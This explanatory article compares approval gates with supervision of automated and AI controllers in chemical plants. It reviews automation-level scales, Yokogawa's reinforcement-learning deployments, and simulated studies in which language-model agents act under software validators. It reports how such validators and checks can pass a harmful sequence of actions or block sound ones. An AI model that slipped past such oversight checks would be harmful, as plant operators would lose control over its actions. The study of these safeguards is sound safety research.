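# Approving or supervising automated industrial systems, and handing control back to people during startups, shutdowns and grade changes

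## What is the difference between approving an automated action and supervising it?

Refineries, power stations and chemical works run under automatic control most of the time, and people in the control room oversee the automation in two main ways. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the system proposes an action and a person must approve it before it takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. Engineers class both as supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy define this in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* as the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

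Engineers have argued about how to divide this work between operator and computer since at least the 1970s. The question has come up again with agents, meaning software that chooses control actions based on the state of the plant. An agent can be a controller that has learned from data or a language model with access to the plant's tools. The question is hardest to answer for startups, shutdowns and product changes, because people often take back some of the control that automation has during steady operation.

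### The layers of control in a chemical plant

Our example is an imaginary plant that makes polystyrene around the clock. Liquid styrene flows into a stirred reactor at 130 °C, stays there for three hours on average while part of it turns into plastic, then flows on to equipment that separates the plastic from the leftover styrene. The reaction gives off heat and runs faster when it is hotter, so a jacket of cooling water around the reactor has to carry the heat away. If the cooling falls behind, temperature and reaction rate drive each other up. The temperature also affects the length of the plastic's molecules and therefore how easily it flows when molten, one of the properties customers specify.

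Müller and Oehm (2018), in *Process industries versus discrete processing*, reviewed the literature on operators' work and compared process plants with packaging lines. When trays of yoghurt fall off a conveyor, the operators stop the machines, clear up and start again. Operators can't pause a chemical reaction in the same way, so it continues even if they aren't ready. It responds nonlinearly and after a delay, and a fault can ruin the whole product. According to Müller and Oehm, process operators need to act at the right moment, but not necessarily fast.

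The lowest layer of automation is regulatory control, the fast feedback loops that hold flows, levels, temperatures and pressures at their setpoints. The reactor's temperature controller measures the temperature every second or so, compares it with the setpoint of 130 °C and opens or closes the cooling valve to reduce the difference. In automatic mode, the controller uses a setpoint that the operator has typed in. In cascade mode, it takes the setpoint from another controller. In manual mode, it stops correcting, and the operator sets the valve opening directly.

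Many plants have a model predictive controller above the regulatory loops. It uses a model of the process to forecast how temperature, output and product quality will respond to possible changes in several variables at once. It picks the best sequence of moves within the plant's limits, sends only the first move to the loops as new setpoints, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements, typically about a minute later. Some plants also have a real-time optimiser, a program that calculates the economic targets.

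Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz write in *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* that model predictive control can take over part of the operator's mental work, but that operators still supervise it, coordinate the automatic functions and respond to alarms. Most abnormal situations, the disturbances that regulatory control cannot correct, still need a person to decide what to do, usually with limited time and incomplete information about the plant.

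If the operator fails to regain control, the safety instrumented system shuts down all or part of the plant. This system is separate from the equipment described so far and has its own sensors and valves. In the polystyrene plant, it might act at 160 °C by closing the feed and injecting a chemical that stops the reaction. Engineers call such an automatic shutdown a trip. The system acts without approval or a veto period, so it limits the damage from a bad approval or a missed intervention, but a trip means lost production and a restart.

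An agent in this structure may replace the model predictive controller, or it may work at a higher level and change targets as an operator would.

### One setpoint change, with approval and with supervision

Suppose an agent calculates that running a reactor at 132 °C instead of 130 °C would increase output and keep the product within specification.

An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person consents to it. With one in place, this calculation ends in a message on the operator's screen giving the new setpoint and the expected gain. The operator checks whether the equipment downstream can take more plastic and whether the cooling valve, which may already be 85% open on a hot afternoon, can handle the extra heat. Once the operator agrees, the software changes the temperature controller's setpoint to 132 °C, and the regulatory loop brings the reactor to that temperature. If the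 operator is on the telephone or busy with an alarm elsewhere, the proposal waits and the reactor stays at 130 °C.

Under supervision, the agent writes 132 into the controller at once. The change appears in the event log, the temperature trend starts to rise within minutes, and the laboratory sees the effect on the product some hours later. The operator isn't asked to respond, and the change stands if they do nothing. To reverse it, they have to notice it unprompted, work out that the cooling valve is running out of travel, and act before it does. Overriding the change doesn't remove the plastic that has already formed at the higher temperature, which stays mixed with the rest for hours.

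If an operator stops paying attention, a plant that requires approval may miss an improvement, whereas a plant that relies on supervision will carry out whatever the agent has decided, good or bad. But an approval gate only protects against wrong actions, not late ones. If the cooling pump fails and the agent proposes starting the standby pump, the reactor gets hotter every minute the proposal waits for approval. Borghesan and colleagues observe that the reactions of control-room operators are usually not time critical, which makes approval more practical in a process plant than in a car, for example. The exception is an abnormal situation, where time is short.

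Approval and supervision also place different demands on a person's attention. Approval requires the operator to review each proposal, so the work grows with the number of proposals. If the model predictive controller in the example recalculates once a minute, it produces 720 sets of moves in a twelve-hour shift, and at thirty seconds each the operator would spend six hours checking the output of one controller. The regulatory loops make a correction every second, which is too fast for a person to approve each one. Approval gates therefore make sense at a higher level, for changes of target and for single steps such as starting a pump or diverting a flow. Supervision takes almost no attention per action, so it is not limited by the number of actions in this way, but the operator must stay watchful all the time, including during long stretches when nothing needs doing. Those stretches can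 lead to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people intervene more slowly or less well after a period of automatic control.

Thirty seconds may also be too little time. Müller and Oehm describe operators who hear an unusual noise from a pump and suspect cavitation, in which bubbles form where the pressure in the liquid drops too low and then implode against the metal. The operators could raise the liquid level in the upstream vessel, if it has room; slow the pump, which reduces production; or change the ratio of the inflows, which may ruin the product. To judge a proposal to slow the pump properly, an operator needs to know about the other two remedies and the day's priorities, such as whether a customer is waiting for an urgent order. A message with a single recommendation and two buttons doesn't include this information.

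A veto with a time limit is a third arrangement, between approval and open-ended supervision. For example, the agent announces that it will raise the setpoint to 132 °C in ten minutes, and it does so unless the operator objects. On the screen this can look exactly like an approval gate, with a message, a countdown and a button. If the proposal lapses when the countdown ends, the person still has to approve it and the arrangement is human-in-the-loop. If the proposal goes ahead, silence counts as consent and the arrangement is a form of human-on-the-loop, but unlike supervision without notice, it warns the operator before anything changes. The warning is useful only if the operator has time to act on it, and ten minutes that would be ample on a quiet night may be far too short during a flood of alarms.

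### Ten levels and four stages

The usual scale for such arrangements comes from work on underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a person on the surface and a computer could share control of remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation. Their original table ran to three pages. Below is a paraphrase of the short version that most later writers reproduce, with a column that applies it to the polystyrene reactor.

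| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing about the setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | It stays at 130 °C |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It stays at 130 °C |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It stays at 130 °C |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It stays at 130 °C |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It stays at 130 °C |
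| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It goes to 132 °C when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It is already at 132 °C, and the operator receives a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It is already at 132 °C, and no message comes |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It is already at 132 °C, perhaps without a message |
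| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It is already at 132 °C |

Human-in-the-loop, in the sense of approval, is level 5. Level 4 is close, but the computer only advises and the operator enters the new setpoint by hand. The veto with a time limit is level 6. Supervision without advance notice is closest to level 7, but it also requires a means of override, which the short list leaves out because it covers only what the computer tells the person afterwards. Level 8 can also support supervision in a plant, since the operator's ordinary displays show the setpoint whether or not the agent reports the change.

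The short version of the 1978 table leaves out some of the original. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, found that the original had separate columns for the person's functions and the computer's, with arrows showing which steps depended on which. They also found that level 6 originally had the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the later list gives the person a restricted time to veto. The 1978 wording requires the designer to leave enough time, but the later wording would allow a five-second countdown.

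Johnson and colleagues have deeper objections to the scale. Sheridan and Verplank titled their table as one for "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to whole systems. A plant has no single level. In Borghesan and colleagues' example of three process units, the regulatory control of one unit runs without human supervision, while the layer that coordinates the whole plant divides the work between software and an operator. The order of the levels is also doubtful, because a computer that filters the options for a person who cannot find any others has already made much of the choice, even though offering options sounds more modest than choosing one. The cavitation example shows how easily that could happen at an approval gate.

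They also distinguish two senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the capacity to do a task without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. The same program, with the same skill, can either wait for approval or act under supervision. Requiring approval reduces its self-directedness but does not change its self-sufficiency. The requirement is therefore no evidence that the software needs help with the task, and removing it does not make the software any better.

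In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the ten levels by dividing a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. The degree of automation then describes how much of the work the machine does across all four. The approval gate falls between deciding and acting. In the reactor example, the agent reads the sensors, forecasts the effect and selects 132 °C under both arrangements, which differ only in the last step. The four stages also show, as the ten levels do not, that an operator may hold a veto over an action but have handed over all the sensing and analysis on which a sensible veto would depend. Johnson and colleagues accept that the stages reflect real differences between functions, but object that they ignore how the functions depend on one another.

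### Two meanings of "in the loop"

The phrase "in the loop" has a second meaning that conflicts with the first. For a control engineer, a loop is the circuit of measuring, comparing and correcting, and a person is in it when they do the correcting. Many human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the phrase this way. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), a NASA researcher's essay for air traffic controllers, describes people as in the loop when they have direct control, like the driver of a manual car in city traffic. They are on the loop when they supervise automation and must be ready to step in, and out of the loop when they have no control, or no feedback about what the machine is doing.

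In AI governance, the loop is the path from a decision to its execution, and a person in the loop checks a decision before it is carried out. Military writing on drones and autonomous weapons helped spread this usage, along with the phrase "on the loop". In a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. Human Rights Watch made the same distinction in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command, while an on-the-loop weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it.

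The human-factors and AI-policy vocabularies agree fairly well about "on the loop" but disagree about approval. Barshi describes airline dispatchers who increasingly rely on machine-learning programs for their flight plans. The programs weigh winds, aircraft weight, crew hours and many other factors in ways the dispatchers mostly cannot see, so Barshi counts the dispatchers as out of the loop. If a dispatcher has to sign off the plan before the flight can use it, a writer on AI policy would call the same person in the loop. Both descriptions are correct, because the policy writer is referring to the dispatcher's authority and Barshi is referring to how well the dispatcher understands what is going on. The polystyrene operator who approves a change to 132 °C has authority over it because of the approval gate, but may or may not have that understanding. The term "out-of-the-loop problem" comes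 from human factors, so a person can have this problem while approving every action.

### Transitions of the plant and handovers of control

Borghesan and colleagues describe today's advanced control and optimisation as designed for steady running around the plant's nominal conditions. A transition is a change in operating state that takes the plant away from those conditions or back to them.

During a startup, operators bring the plant from rest to steady production. The polystyrene reactor starts cold, and styrene must be hot to react at a useful rate, so the jacket first heats the vessel. Once the reaction supplies heat, the jacket has to cool the vessel. The right response to a falling temperature can therefore change within a few hours. A shutdown returns the plant to rest, either as planned or because of a trip.

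A grade change moves the running plant from one product specification to another, for example from a stiff polystyrene made at 130 °C to an easier-flowing one made at 145 °C. The temperature changes much sooner than the product does, because the old plastic leaves the vessel gradually. In a perfectly stirred reactor where material stays for an average of τ hours, the share of the old contents left after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/τ). If τ is three hours, 37% remains after three hours and 5% after nine. For much of that time, the reactor makes material that meets neither specification. Borghesan and colleagues say that having many grades and changing between them often helps make a plant complex to operate, and so harder to automate.

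A handover is the passing of control between automation and a person, in either direction. The word "transition" is often used for this too. Barshi uses it both for an aircraft's autopilot moving from one state to the next and for a pilot moving from on the loop to in it. In a plant, transitions and handovers need separate names because each can happen without the other. A model predictive controller may take the reactor through a whole grade change while the operator only watches, so the plant goes through a transition with no handover. An operator may also switch the temperature controller to manual to test a sticking valve while the plant is running steadily, which is a handover but not a transition. Borghesan and colleagues describe a handover to the machine, in which a remote control room loses its link to the site and the automation has to take over from the people, or shut the plant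 down or pause it safely.

After an operator rejects a proposal or vetoes an action, the agent keeps running and will soon propose or do something else. A handover happens only when the operator takes the controller out of the agent's reach, for example by switching it to manual. The operator must then make every later correction. A trip can cause a transition and a handover at the same time. The protective equipment shuts the reactor down, the controllers for steady running no longer suit the state of the plant, and the operator takes over a process that has just changed under automatic control.

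## What do AI agents control in industrial plants today, and who checks them?

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, distinguishes three uses of AI in a control room by how much freedom the AI has to act. In the most cautious, the AI suggests a setpoint and the operator decides whether to enter it. In the second, the AI enters the setpoint and the regulatory loops carry it out. In the third, which the company calls autonomous control, the AI sets the valve openings directly. On the polystyrene reactor, it would move the cooling valve with no temperature controller in between. Yokogawa (2022) published this classification alongside the results of a trial in which its own AI moved valves.

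AI agents that act without approval now run parts of at least two working plants, both using Yokogawa's technology. Nearly all public information about their performance, including the figures below, comes from Yokogawa and its customers.

### Reinforcement learning at a gas plant and a chemical plant

Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated AI agents directly control the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam so that it can be reused. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a score its designers have defined. They learned on a simulator of the plant. After assessing them there, Yokogawa connected them to the plant's control system in three phases,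 until they controlled the core of the unit. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press account, the plant kept its existing interlocks, the automatic logic that blocks or forces an action when a set condition holds.

Yokogawa reports initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity and far fewer manual interventions by operators, which implies that operators still made some. The company announced these figures while a detailed evaluation was still under way, and did not explain what it had compared them with. It also did not state how far the agents may move the process, what takes over if someone switches them off, or whether they run during startup or shutdown.

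More is known about an older installation in Yokkaichi, Japan, where the same learning method has controlled part of a chemical plant since 2022. The plant, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Two valves have to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible instead of fresh steam. Rain or snow could quickly upset this balance. Operators used to set both valves by hand because neither ordinary feedback control nor the more advanced software above it could cope.

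Yokogawa and JSR gave the AI at Yokkaichi control of the valves in steps. It first learned on a simulator that Yokogawa had built from the plant's design data. The two companies then checked its choices against old operating records, including what it did when problems occurred, and against live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. At this stage, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves, which made the arrangement human-in-the-loop. It became human-on-the-loop once the companies connected the AI to the valves.

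The AI then ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa reports that the operators only had to monitor it and that "basically, no human intervention was required". But one member of the plant's staff remembers getting several calls from operators asking if it was all right to stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had a way to stop it but weren't sure they should use it. An override is less useful if the person on shift has to call someone before using it, particularly when the process is moving quickly. The staff now say the operators are comfortable with the AI, and they don't describe any case in which it was wrong.

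If something goes wrong, the staff told Yokogawa, "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". The DCS, or distributed control system, is the set of computers that runs the plant's ordinary loops. But before the AI, an operator set these two valves by hand, and one of the staff said a person can't operate both at the same time. Unless the plant has since found another way to automate the valves, stopping the AI gives an operator back the job that was hard enough to justify using it. The safety instrumented system remains in place beneath both the AI and the DCS. The AI model in use keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and the plant hopes to tighten this to 2%, but the company gives no limit on how far or how fast the AI may move the valves.

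ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023 after almost a year of use. Yokogawa (2023) reports that control stayed stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C over the seasons, and that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. The 40% is measured against the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, which may be less than the column's total steam use.

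The trial also spanned a planned maintenance shutdown, after which the AI resumed control. Yokogawa presents it as a strength that the same AI model could stay in use even though engineers had modified the plant during a routine shutdown. But the company later wrote that a new, more stable version of the model started in April 2022, after the maintenance. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different shutdowns. Yokogawa doesn't state in either account who controlled the column while the plant was shutting down or starting up. The year of operation is therefore evidence of how the AI controlled a running plant in changing weather, but not of how it handled transitions.

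| | Yokkaichi, before the AI was connected | Yokkaichi, since 2022 | Fadhili, announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Butadiene distillation column | The same column | Acid gas removal unit |
| Who acts | Operators type in the AI's valve settings | The AI moves two valves | The agents control the unit |
| Stated limits on authority | The operator's consent | Two valves, with existing interlocks | Existing interlocks |
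| Fallback | Operators carry on by hand | Staff stop the AI and return to ordinary control | Not stated |
| Use during startup or shutdown | Not stated | Not stated; resumed after a maintenance shutdown | Not stated |

### A language model for abnormal situations

Yokogawa's agents control one unit continuously, but handling an abnormal situation requires finding the cause of a disturbance and choosing a remedy that may lie in another part of the plant. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026), of the chemical company SABIC, tested whether language models could do this on a simulated plant without a person approving their actions. The models work through intermediate steps before they answer and had no special training for the task.

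The simulated plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, which control researchers have used as a shared test case since 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that recycles gas and a stripper that purifies the product. It also has 41 measurements and 12 valves or other controls. The plant is unstable without control, and it shuts down automatically if the reactor reaches 175 °C or a pressure of 3,000 kPa, or if the liquid in any of three vessels gets too high or too low.

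Alhazmi built two conventional controllers for comparison, both from a published control strategy. The complete version adds two protective components to the basic loops. Composition trims correct the mix of reactants and keep the product on grade, and override loops cut production as the plant nears a limit. The basic version has both components switched off. The language model worked above the basic version and could switch the components on.

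A new alarm called up the model, and so did a routine check every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. The software gave it a summary of the plant's state with the active alarms, the distance to each limit, the time left before reaching it and the recent trends. The model then had to name a cause from a fixed list and choose one action. It could:

- change one of nine setpoints within set limits;
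- switch on one of the two protective components;
- start one of four prepared procedures, such as a staged 25% cut in production;
- do nothing;
- order an orderly shutdown.

It could not move a valve directly, because the interface had no command for that.

A validator, a separate program with no language model, checked each choice against fixed rules on the size and frequency of changes. For setpoint changes and the protective components, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected an action if the simulated plant tripped only with the action, tripped noticeably sooner with it, or lost too much of its safety margin. The model could revise a rejected proposal once. Accepted actions took effect after a simulated delay of three minutes.

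In one run, a reactant's composition drifted and the reactor pressure began to rise, setting off an alarm after 2.9 hours. The model tested the composition trims in its own copy of the simulation, then switched them on. Later it cut production and adjusted the reactor level. The pressure stayed below the limit for the full 48 hours. Under the basic controller alone, the same disturbance tripped the plant after about six hours.

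The benchmark has 13 scenarios. Five contain disturbances that basic control can handle, five contain disturbances that trip the plant under basic control, and three are grade changes that basic control can't complete. Alhazmi ran each scenario with three different patterns of measurement noise, for 39 runs per controller. A run counted as a success if the plant neither tripped nor shut down. Basic control succeeded in 24 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the study's main model, succeeded in all 39 when set to reason at length and in 38 at a lower setting. Of the two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 39 and GLM-5.2 in 37. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost 7 cents a run, compared with $2.32 for Claude Sonnet 5.

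The gap between 39 and 24 is weaker evidence of the model's reasoning than it seems. All 15 failures of basic control came from the five scenarios that Alhazmi had selected because basic control trips in them and the complete conventional controller does not. That controller also succeeded in all 39 runs. The components needed to prevent the trips were already in the plant but switched off, and the model had to recognise when to switch them on. A scripted table of rules, with the same summary and the same permitted actions, did as well as the main model on this measure. It cut production when the pressure became critical and switched on the protective components when an alarm persisted. Alhazmi acknowledges that engineers had already prepared a component or procedure for every abnormal situation in the benchmark.

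According to Alhazmi, the model's advantage is in diagnosis. In the 15 runs that tripped basic control, the main model named the true cause every time, while the rule table did so only twice. A correct diagnosis would help an operator who has to take over. But the scoring was generous because one correct answer at any point in a run was enough. The models' final answers were less accurate. The rule table was also a weak baseline because it reacts to alarm thresholds without working out a cause.

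In those 15 runs, the main model fed the plant about 19% less of one reactant than the complete conventional controller did, which kept the pressure slightly further from the limit. A plant owner would notice the lost output. Alhazmi suggests that an extra instruction to restore production after the danger has passed could reduce the loss.

The models also acted when the right response was to leave the plant alone. In the scenarios that basic control could handle, 42 of the 60 runs across the four model configurations included at least one unnecessary action. In 41 of those runs, this did no serious harm. In the other, GLM-5.2 mistook a disturbance that would have corrected itself for a combination of faults. It switched on both protective components, cut production and moved several setpoints, and the stripper drained until the plant tripped. If a person had been required to approve the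 models' actions, many of these unnecessary ones would have been extra requests for that person to judge.

The validator had passed every action that led to this trip. It did the same in the two other failures among the 156 runs with language models. In one, the main model at its lower setting attributed an imbalance of reactants to a sticking valve. The other, like this trip, involved GLM-5.2, which first identified the right cause but then switched to treating a loss of feed that had not happened. The validator checks one step at a time, and its simulation, like an operator's training simulator, has no information about the true disturbance, so a series of actions can each pass and still lead to a trip.

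The validator made no difference to the main model's results either. Alhazmi repeated all 39 runs without the six-hour simulation check and again without any validator, and the plant stayed within its limits every time. In the original runs, the simulation check had never rejected anything, and the fixed rules had rejected three proposals that were at or just beyond a limit. Alhazmi concludes that the good decisions were the model's own and that the validator is an independent layer of protection. The first conclusion follows for this model on these scenarios, but the second is less certain because the main model never proposed anything dangerous enough to test the simulation check. The model was limited to the restricted list of actions in every run, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have done with direct access to the valves.

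During grade changes, the main model's performance depended heavily on what the summary showed. At first, the summary listed the product-grade setpoint next to the measured value but didn't give the difference between them, although it did give the distance to every safety limit. When the setpoint for one component of the product dropped from 54% to 40% with no other disturbance, the model did nothing in all three runs, and the product settled 13.6 percentage points away from its target. After Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the model detected the gap, switched on the composition trims and brought the product to grade in all nine grade-change runs.

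These were the only transitions in the study that the model had to complete. Every scenario began with a running plant, so there was no startup, and an orderly shutdown counted as a failure. Alhazmi also did not compare the models with human operators, who might have done better or worse with the same summary. The models' success in simulation is therefore no evidence that a plant would be safer without its operators, and Alhazmi notes that nobody has yet measured how well such results carry over to real equipment.

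### Software that checks an agent's proposals

Alhazmi's validator is an approval gate that uses software instead of a person. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared five ways of doing this on another simulated plant, which turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. An agent could change setpoints and the feed rate, start standby pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment, but it could not override the plant's 11 interlocks. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 scenarios, each with one to three faults.

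The simplest check confirmed only that a command was valid before the software carried it out. In the second, another call to the same language model reviewed the proposal. The third simulated the next 30 minutes and looked for an action that would restore normal operation, or at least do better than no action. The fourth applied fixed rules that required the agent to cite measurements from a trusted log, name the hazard, and show that it had the authority to act and had followed the procedure. The agent's own diagnosis didn't count as evidence. The fifth combined these rules with a simulation that checked for breaches of the safety limits.

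The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. GPT-5 nano, a small model from OpenAI, appears twice because the researchers tested it on two schedules. In one, it could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other, which they used for all four models, new events such as alarms prompted each decision.

| Model and schedule | Valid command only | Second model call | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
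|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, every five minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, on events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, on events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, on events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, on events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Checking helped most with Llama, the smallest of the open models, and with GPT-5 nano when it intervened repeatedly. It made almost no difference for the other two models. Review by a second call to the same model was the least reliable check, and the paper notes that the two calls may share the same mistakes. Each combination was run only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance. The rules may also have helped Llama produce a usable command by making it fill in a structured record. It did nothing after a simple pump failure without the rules, but started the standby pump within two and a half minutes when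 it had them.

In one case, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column sprang a leak. GPT-5 nano, acting without a check, lowered the setpoint for the drum's level, so the controller drew off more liquid while the drum was already draining. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, whereas it would have run for about 36 minutes with no agent. With the simulation check, the agent's pipeline instead reduced the feed and the amount of liquid returning to the column, and the plant kept running until the leak ended. But in four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits, so no check could have prevented a violation by choosing better among the agent's proposals.

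The simulated plant also paused while the agent and the checks ran. Mistral with the simulation check took an average of 405 seconds per decision, nearly seven minutes. The quickest fault in the set, the loss of the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column, stops an unattended plant in about the same time. In a plant that kept running, such a decision could arrive too late. GPT-5 nano took 28 seconds with the rules and about two minutes with the simulation.

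A check can also be too strict. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model choose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a program copied the column's state, simulated the next 30 minutes and tested the result against nine limits. If the result failed any of them, the program blocked the change and kept the last accepted target. In one set of 250 runs, the program intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the column's required purity was exactly at one of the safety limits, where even a sensible proposal can fail the test. Rosenthal also counts 318 harmful proposals that the program corrected, and concludes that engineers have to design the product specification, the safety limits and the check together.

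In the same study, the agent without the check did better than a tuned model predictive controller at moving the column to new targets away from its normal operating point. But it accumulated about ten times as much error as the controller when holding the column steady against disturbances. Rosenthal therefore recommends model predictive control for ordinary running and an agent with a check only where the targets need rethinking. A grade change might be such a case, although Rosenthal tested only a column that was already running.

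These systems also differ in what happens when the agent finds no acceptable action. Rosenthal's program keeps the old target. In OperAItor, the agent gets up to four attempts, after which most of the checks leave the plant to its ordinary controllers and interlocks. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, set a time limit instead. Their agents propose a recovery plan for a fault, and software tests it against the interlocks, the operating limits and a simulation before it is carried out. If no plan passes in time, a separate safety system puts the plant into a safe state. They tried this on two simulated units, a batch mixer and a stirred reactor. In all three designs the fallback is automatic, so none of the experiments tested what would happen if the agent failed and an operator had to take over a plant in trouble.

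## Does approving each action keep the operator in control?

The main argument for an approval gate is that the operator can stop a wrong proposal before it reaches the plant. Each request also brings the operator's attention back to the process, and each answer leaves a record of who agreed to what.

This depends on the operator examining proposals well enough to find the bad ones. In 1997, the human-factors researchers Kaber and Endsley classed operators who accept or reject a computer's actions as out of the loop.

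### Judging a proposal and forming one

Suppose the polystyrene reactor is getting hotter and the flow of cooling water is low. An operator without an agent has to work out what could be reducing the flow. The pump may be failing, or a valve downstream of it may be sticking. The operator can tell which by checking the pressure at the pump's outlet, which drops if the pump is failing and rises if the valve is blocking the flow.

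Suppose an agent proposes starting the standby pump because the main pump is failing. The operator checks the flow, sees that it is low, as the proposal implies, and approves. The reading is accurate, but a valve fault would explain it equally well. In that case, a second pump will do little and the reactor will keep heating up.

In their 2025 position paper *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke call it backward reasoning when a person starts from a finished conclusion and tries to make sense of it. That person may end up passively supervising the machine's analysis. Some designers make people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holmberg and colleagues think this can re-engage people, but point out that those people must still interpret a separate analysis afterwards, with their own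 first guess in mind.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of thoroughly examining the available information. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. Professionals make these errors too. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), pilots with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid was right, and fewer when it was wrong. A wrong aid did more harm when it recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

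### One wrong diagnosis after many correct ones

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared an approval gate with simpler kinds of advice in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). They trained 56 engineering students to look after a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which normally ran by itself. When a valve or sensor failed, the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair.

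Three groups of 14 students had an automated aid:

- For the first group, it only diagnosed the fault.
- For the second, it also listed the necessary actions, which the students carried out themselves.
- For the third, it did everything once the student had confirmed its diagnosis and plan, as in an approval gate.

The fourth group had no aid. All the students could call up tank levels, flows and trends to investigate a fault. The researchers warned those with an aid that it was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

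The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours. Students with an aid ordered the right repair almost every time, compared with 91% of the time for those without. The approval group was quickest, taking 21 seconds on average to order the right repair, while the other two aided groups took 28 seconds with the same diagnoses. The approval group seems to have been faster partly because it checked less. For the most complex faults, students could tell two possible causes apart only by changing something in the system and watching the response, and those in the approval group tended to skip this step.

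The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis. Five of the 14 students in the approval group accepted it, as did six of those who received only a diagnosis and seven of those who also received a list of actions. The groups were so small that the differences between these three could easily be due to chance. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The approval step caught some errors, since nine students refused a repair that a fully automatic system would have ordered. But the students who were asked for approval did worse than those who had to diagnose the fault themselves. Which arrangement is better overall depends on how often the aid is wrong. Taken at face value, these figures favour approval over unaided diagnosis unless the aid is wrong about one time in four or more. That estimate rests on 14 students and a single wrong diagnosis, and it treats all mistakes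 as equally serious, although some would harm a plant more than others.

Requiring more checks might not have helped much. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. The students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading than before, while the others had kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in.

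The researchers gave the approval version of the aid to another 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had responded to the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped necessary checks. Of the five who had made all the checks, four could not correctly report what they had just looked at, and three of those four remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and approved anyway. A log of the displays an operator opened before approving is therefore not evidence that the operator understood them.

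Seeing the aid fail early made students much less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only 2 of those 44 accepted the later one, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct advice until then. The first group's trust in the aid had largely recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking more thoroughly than the others.

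At the end of the first experiment, all the students worked without the aid. Those who had used one could still diagnose faults as well as before. The two groups that had carried out the corrective actions themselves had become better at keeping the oxygen within range, but the approval group had become slightly worse. The effect was weak, though it appeared after only two hours with the aid. In a plant, an operator would need this control skill after switching off an agent and taking over its work.

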